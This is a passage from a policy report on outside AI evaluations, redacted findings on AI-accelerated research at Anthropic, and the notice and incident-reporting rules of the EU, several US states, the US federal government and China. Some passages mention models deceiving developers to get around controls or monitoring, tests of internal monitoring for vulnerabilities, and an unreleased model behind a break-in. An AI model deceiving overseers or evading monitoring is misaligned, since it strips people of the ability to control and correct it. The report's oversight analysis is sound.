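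In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. Even a short delay can matter, because a warning published after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

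| Engagement | Scope | Access | Pay | Company's power over publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | How fast Anthropic improves its models, and how much AI contributes | Internal data and about 15 interviews; no trial of unreleased models | None, apart from free use of AI models | Could redact anything non-public | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 |
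| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like, for six people | None, apart from free use of AI models | Narrow redactions; no veto | Under way since October 2026 |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less than METR's | Anthropic pays | Greater than over METR | Both companies plan to invest over five years |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed with each; Apollo's covers attempts to subvert controls | Depends on the agreed scope | METR takes no money from AI companies | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Four months for Apollo |

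An assessment's usefulness depends on more than access and publication rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Her point about repeatable tests is still a good one, because outsiders cannot repeat an analysis if its data stay secret.

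### Who pays the assessors

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of their computing services for free. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore has less to lose financially from offending a developer than a firm that depends on fees does, but it still needs developers to give it access.

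Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will be in charge of testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, but it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

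Accenture and Anthropic also do other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant other business of this kind. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still hurt sales of its Claude services.

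Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, may have the opposite conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The most detailed findings so far come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which set out to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, models could become dangerous faster than companies and governments can prepare.

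The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to those models.

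METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score to compare models over time. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

The unreleased models greatly affected this result. Someone who looked only at public models could explain the rise as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal scores rule this explanation out. The scores also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was more cautious and concluded only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. It could place an unreleased model on the timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. An assessor with only public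 information would not have had those dates or scores.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the estimate's uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied those assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

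The estimate also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later acceleration look larger. In the example above, if its normal pace had been 12 points a year, the same 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.6. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: the earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

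Most of the METR team concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Tasks with clear answers are the easiest to measure, and a model that has become much better at them may have improved less at choosing which experiment to run. The estimate was higher than METR's staff had expected. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations explain the result.

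METR was less sure what caused the acceleration, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace had doubled and AI explained 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace.

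The interviews supported both kinds of explanation. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people who feel that much faster may still spend days waiting for a training run to finish.

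### What the redactions removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, point out where they depended on redacted material, and list the evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers couldn't check its reasoning. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

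Anthropic's most important redaction covers the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government deciding how urgently to act would care more about this forecast than about the exact speed-up so far.

Anthropic said that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. His argument for secrecy is somewhat persuasive, because publishing Anthropic's most effective ways to accelerate research could hasten the danger that METR was assessing. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers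 can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that secrecy does more harm in AI than in older fields because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make the kind of standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, before the assessment came out. An investor can rely on an accountant's signed opinion without seeing the invoices because the profession has agreed on how to examine them. METR had to choose among methods that gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and other researchers need the data to debate that choice.

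More people could scrutinize the full report without it being made public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Other assessors could also examine the confidential version and say whether they agree with METR. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and attackers already target assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

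### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day, METR published a second document that tested one of Anthropic's own statements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

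METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement therefore accurately reported the best estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that is meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low. Cotra went further than her colleagues and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold.

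On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 share registration that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic relied on expectation, basing its judgement on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It could therefore accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

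METR may have influenced this decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic already had all of METR's data, and in August it had privately considered a factor above two plausible. It was also about to sell shares, and US law makes companies liable for material misstatements in a registration document, so its lawyers would have had good reason to examine an optimistic reading of the threshold even without METR's criticism.

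### Which of these are audits?

METR's review of the August risk report comes closest to an external audit. METR compared a specific claim with private evidence and the relevant threshold, and publicly disagreed with the claim. But the review covered only one section of one report, and Anthropic had written both the claim and the threshold. The review drew on 11 weeks of interviews and internal data, which is stronger evidence than an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, requires. Its scope was far narrower than that of an AAL-2 audit.

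The acceleration study was research, because METR was estimating a quantity, not deciding whether Anthropic had complied with anything. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were an evaluation, since they measured a model. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was closer to expert advice, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could judge its reasoning but not check its facts. METR describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and "other published assessments", without using the word "audit".

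The newer engagements could turn out to be evaluations or audits. Accenture's main tasks are evaluations, although Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can also verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which would be auditing. At OpenAI, Apollo intends to test safety claims against evidence from inside the company. That would be an audit of those claims, but only within the work that OpenAI has agreed to open up.

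### What changed inside the companies

The clearest effect on a company's written reasoning came from a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to reflect them. METR published both versions in May, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. The review improved the argument for a decision, but there is no sign that it changed the decision.

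In October, METR published an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, from the same month, describes broader monitoring than the company had when the test began, but that does not prove the test caused the change.

The effects of the other engagements are harder to trace. A company may fix a fault as soon as an assessor mentions it, before anyone writes it down, or it may do nothing. Outsiders could tell which happened if each report came with a dated list of recommendations and the company's response to each.

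### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord's six signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. The timetable Stan sets out names no auditors and sets no minimum terms for access, pay or publication, so each company can negotiate its own. The differences between METR's and Accenture's positions at Anthropic suggest how much the terms could vary.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the accord's commitment with assessors they already use. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", and Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access. Anthropic could count METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation that also evaluates its models) or Accenture, and OpenAI could count any of its four assessors. But the accord's wording requires the assessor to examine whether the company's internal controls work, which a contract limited to testing models, or to one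 part of one model's training, would not cover.

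## When must a regulator be told about a model or its release?

METR and the other outside assessors see what a developer agrees to show them, and they publish on terms the developer has accepted. A regulator can have stronger rights, including the power to demand documents, but it can use them only once it knows that a model exists.

Governments learn about models and their release in different ways. The European Union, California and New York rely on filings, which let the company proceed. The US federal government asks for early access so that officials can test a model before release, though they may have no power to delay it. China's filing system works in practice much like approval.

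| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Contents | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold notice | A model reaches, or will reach, 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Evidence about the threshold; any argument for an exception | Reject the argument; classify the model |
| EU Model Report, for signatories of the Code of Practice | Release in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Capabilities, tests, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risk | Demand more evidence, test the model, restrict or recall it, fine the developer |
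| EU registration | Sale or first use of a stand-alone high-risk system | EU database | Beforehand, from 2 December 2027 | Provider, purpose, status, countries of sale | National authorities can investigate |
| California transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | By release | Uses and restrictions; risk assessments, for large developers | The attorney general can sue |
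| California internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of the assessment | The attorney general can sue over a missing or false summary |
| New York disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, from 1 January 2027 | The company, its owners and its contacts | Penalty of $1,000 a day |
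| US federal review | The developer's choice | National security agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The model itself | Test it; the order gives no power to block it |
| China's filing | Public launch of a service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before launch | Security assessment, training data, test questions | Withhold the filing |

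### The European Union

The EU requires the earliest notice about a particular model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition usually applies first, because companies reserve computing power months ahead. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so a developer that waits until the model passes the threshold will probably notify too late.

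The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it can consist of little more than a compute estimate. A developer that thinks its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold can attach its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the model counts as posing systemic risk. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model anyway, it can classify the model itself. Officials learn little from these filings about what the model can do, since training may have barely started.

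That evidence comes later, in the Safety and Security Model Report that signatories of the Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office. The report describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, the tests and sample answers, the safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. It also explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

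The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the developer promptly sends an interim version. Officials may so receive the detailed evidence three weeks after the public gets the model. Even a developer that reports on time does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

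OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. The Act still requires Meta to test its models and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has warned companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information.

The AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and seek access to a model through its programming interface or source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

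These powers mostly concern models on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model its engineers use for research fits that description. The Commission would still know about the model from the threshold notice, but might struggle to compel the developer to explain how staff were using it.

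Registration of high-risk systems is more for the public's benefit. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system must enter it in an EU database before selling it, but does not have to wait for an official to review the entry. The entry gives the provider's details, the system's purpose, a short account of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. For example, someone rejected by a hiring program could look up who made it and what it is supposed to do. Police and border-control systems go in a section the public cannot see, and systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers.

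### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and secures its unreleased weights. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

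The law leaves the content of those thresholds to the company. A developer can break the law by violating its own framework, so a developer that promises less takes on less legal risk. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that under this approach companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They also conclude that California will need to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

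A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. State officials get the report when the public does, so they may have no time to ask questions before the release.

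Under the statute, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Sending a model to METR for tests would not count as deployment, but giving a bank early access so that it can defend its network probably would. The transparency report would then be due weeks before the public launch.

California also requires reporting on internal use, which few other laws do. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

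This duty has several weaknesses. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and can choose the timetable. It does not have to send anything before its staff start using a particular model. The developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the statute does not define "extensively". The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but is not required to review the summaries, and it cannot order a developer to stop using a model.

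Only the attorney general can enforce these rules against developers, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The attorney general may find the filings most useful as evidence, because a company whose private tests contradicted its published summary would have to explain the difference.

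### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaces this ban with duties much like California's, including the published framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries.

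*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licence, the statement does not need officials' approval. It names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but includes nothing about a model's risks. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands, and need not file a new statement for each model.

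The penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The statement is mainly useful because it gives officials the name of someone to call when they hear about a dangerous model.

New York's internal-use rule is somewhat stronger than California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) allows a developer to depart from the three-month schedule only if the state office agrees. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas the sharing provision in California's law mentions only incident and employee reports. Fines for missing or false filings rise to $3 million after a first violation. The office can also write new reporting rules, for instance by requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Its rules may matter more than the differences between the two statutes.

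Illinois has passed a similar law. Its disclosure duty begins on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them.

### The federal order

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal officials would see the model itself rather than a report about it. The order directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

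A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the model before everyone else to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners. Many accounts instead describe it as a review before public release. If the trusted partners then have the model for two weeks, the government could first see it 44 days before the public does. Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days of government access.

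The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the administration completed in August but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

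Results from near-final versions are more relevant to the product, since a developer may change an early model a great deal. But preferring them means the government will usually see a model after the developer's staff have been using it for some time. The framework also leaves out open models, for which a review before release would be especially valuable because a developer cannot recall published weights.

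The new review adds to older arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join a voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had already joined.

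A company can decline to take part, and the government may then learn nothing about its model. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if officials define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. Gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems also makes those systems a more attractive target for attackers. The NSA nevertheless wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

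### Is the federal review really voluntary?

The order states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot rely on the order to impose such requirements, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Export control law is the most important of those other powers. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government used it to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before making them available again. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Wilson Sonsini had noted that the order's bar on licensing does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for such controls.

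On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-vetted organisations. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model publicly on 9 July.

Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary" preapproval regime and says the Anthropic and OpenAI cases confirm this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that officials can suspend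 a company's main product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen.

In both June cases, the government strongly influenced when the public could use a model, which is much closer to approval than to early access. But both cases came before officials had finished the framework, and neither shows that a company must pass the new review. A developer that declines the review may face no consequences or an export restriction, and no published rule specifies which.

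De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of procedure. When GPT-5.6 was under review, nobody outside could tell when the 30-day period started, what would justify an extension or what would happen at the end. About 100 organisations had early access, but the government had not published how it chose them. Developers had no clear way to appeal.

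She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. The deadline would matter most to a company still waiting for officials to clear or refuse its model. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually demand a decision and challenge a refusal. The federal process can delay a release as a licensing requirement can, but it does not give the developer those protections.

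Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. If they published the benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which capabilities worried the NSA. But these reasons apply more to the tests than to the rules around them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

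De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered the controls but kept its assessment methods secret. It could also publish a capability or compute threshold above which developers should expect a review. A public threshold would let companies plan, though it would be imperfect because a developer can improve a model after its main training run with relatively little extra compute.

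On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they argue that sharing it only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it also stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release.

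The public may also learn less about what government testers find. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes keeping specific technical findings secret but publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

### China's filing system

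In China, companies cannot launch some generative AI services until officials have processed their filings. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public.

The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It submits a security assessment, information about its training data, and a set of test questions. Officials can test the service and ask for changes before the application goes to the national office. A successful applicant receives a filing number, which it displays to users. The regulator had listed 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025.

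The law calls this a filing, but a company cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public without a filing number. The tests also cover different dangers from the Western rules, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass easily. A 2024 technical standard requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions, on topics such as subversion, discrimination and commercial secrets.

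The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning. It argues that an American government that vetted models before release could demand concessions from developers, because it would control their access to revenue. The concessions might begin with safety and extend to what a model may say. This is a serious objection to approval at an official's discretion, but it has less force against a rule with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which a court could enforce.

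China's measures are the strictest of these regimes, but they do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most internal use.

### A filing calendar for 2027

Suppose an American company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a new closed model. The company has signed the EU Code, has already published a framework, and operates in California, New York and Illinois. Training passes 10²⁵ operations on 1 March 2027 and finishes above 10²⁶ later that month. Staff begin using the model on 1 April, and the company releases it everywhere except China on 1 June. The company sends its internal-use summaries to California and New York at the end of each calendar quarter.

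| Date in 2027 | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January | Current disclosure statements on file | New York and Illinois |
| 15 March at the latest | Notice that the model meets the EU threshold | European Commission |
| 31 March | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk, which may not cover the new model | California and New York |
| 1 April | Nothing specific to the start of internal use | Nobody |
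| 2 May, if the company chooses | Start of 30 days of federal access, with no separate stage for trusted partners | National security agencies |
| By 1 June | Transparency report | The public, under California and New York law |
| By 1 June | Model Report, or an interim version soon after release | EU AI Office |
| By 1 June | Public summary of the content used for training | The public, under EU law |
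| 22 June | Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay | EU AI Office |
| 30 June | Next quarterly summary of internal-use risk | California and New York |

The EU notice could be due earlier than 15 March. If the company began training on 4 January with a firm plan to exceed 10²⁵ operations, it already knew that the model would meet the threshold, so its two-week notice period would end on 18 January.

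Releasing the model to trusted partners first would make other dates earlier. If the partners received the model on 15 May, a full 30 days of federal access would begin on 15 April. The company should then also publish its transparency reports by 15 May, because California and New York both define deployment broadly enough to include customers who get a model early.

To release the model to the public in China on 1 June as well, the company would have to complete the Chinese filing by then. China is the only place on the list where missing paperwork would by itself block the release until officials had acted.

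### Internal use before any notice

In this example, staff use the model for 61 days before its release. During that time, no authority is certain to receive evidence of what the model can do. The Commission knows how much computing power went into it, and New York has a contact for the developer. The first summary covering the model's internal use may reach the two states on 30 June, 90 days after that use began and 29 days after the public launch.

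The delay depends heavily on the company's schedule. If its summaries were due at the end of April instead, officials could read about the model after 29 days. They would still receive only a summary of whatever assessment the company had chosen to make. An accident during the delay could trigger a separate report, but only if it met the legal definition of an incident.

Developers have reasonable arguments for light rules before release. An unfinished model may change every few days, so a detailed report on it would soon be out of date. Far fewer people can misuse the model than after release. A filing that describes an unreleased capability could also leak, and a competitor or a foreign government might learn more from it than the regulator does.

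These arguments are weaker when a company uses a model widely in its own systems, because a fault could spread to the next model before any outsider has examined the first. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were also unreleased. Early access might not have helped, because the federal framework favours versions close to release.

A short notice would meet many of the developers' objections. A developer could report that its staff were about to start using the model and list the model's permissions and active safeguards, without disclosing test results. New York's new office may be able to require a similar notice without new legislation, because the RAISE Act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency.

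## When must an incident be reported, and what follows?

The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A safety committee would therefore never have reviewed it for release, and no filing due at release would have described it. Other failures appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways its testers did not foresee. In both cases, officials depend on incident reports from the developer.

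If a reporting rule covers only incidents that cause deaths, officials won't hear about the near misses that came before them. But if it covers all odd behavior by a model under test, the few important reports could get lost among thousands of others. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have mostly set a high threshold for reporting.

### What counts as an incident

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights.

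California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

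Only the deception clause covers a warning sign. The others require someone to be hurt, or damage on the scale of a catastrophe.

| Text | What counts | First report due | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (rules apply from December 2027) | The four harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Provider becomes aware of the incident | National authority |
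| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The four harms | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The four harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
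| California SB 53 | The four events | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same four events | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

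Legislators in both states had earlier passed broader definitions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a frontier model acting without a user's request, if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

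### Deadlines, first reports and secrecy

A short reporting deadline is of little use if it starts to run late. Suppose a developer notices strange activity on day 0 and takes 20 days to determine that it was a critical safety incident. A 72-hour deadline that runs from that determination expires on day 23. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery expires on day 15, eight days earlier, if the law treats day 0 as the day of discovery.

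It can also be hard to establish when a company discovered an incident. An engineer may see a model do something forbidden weeks before anyone responsible for legal filings hears of it. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, the developer needs a way for its test teams to alert its lawyers quickly. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

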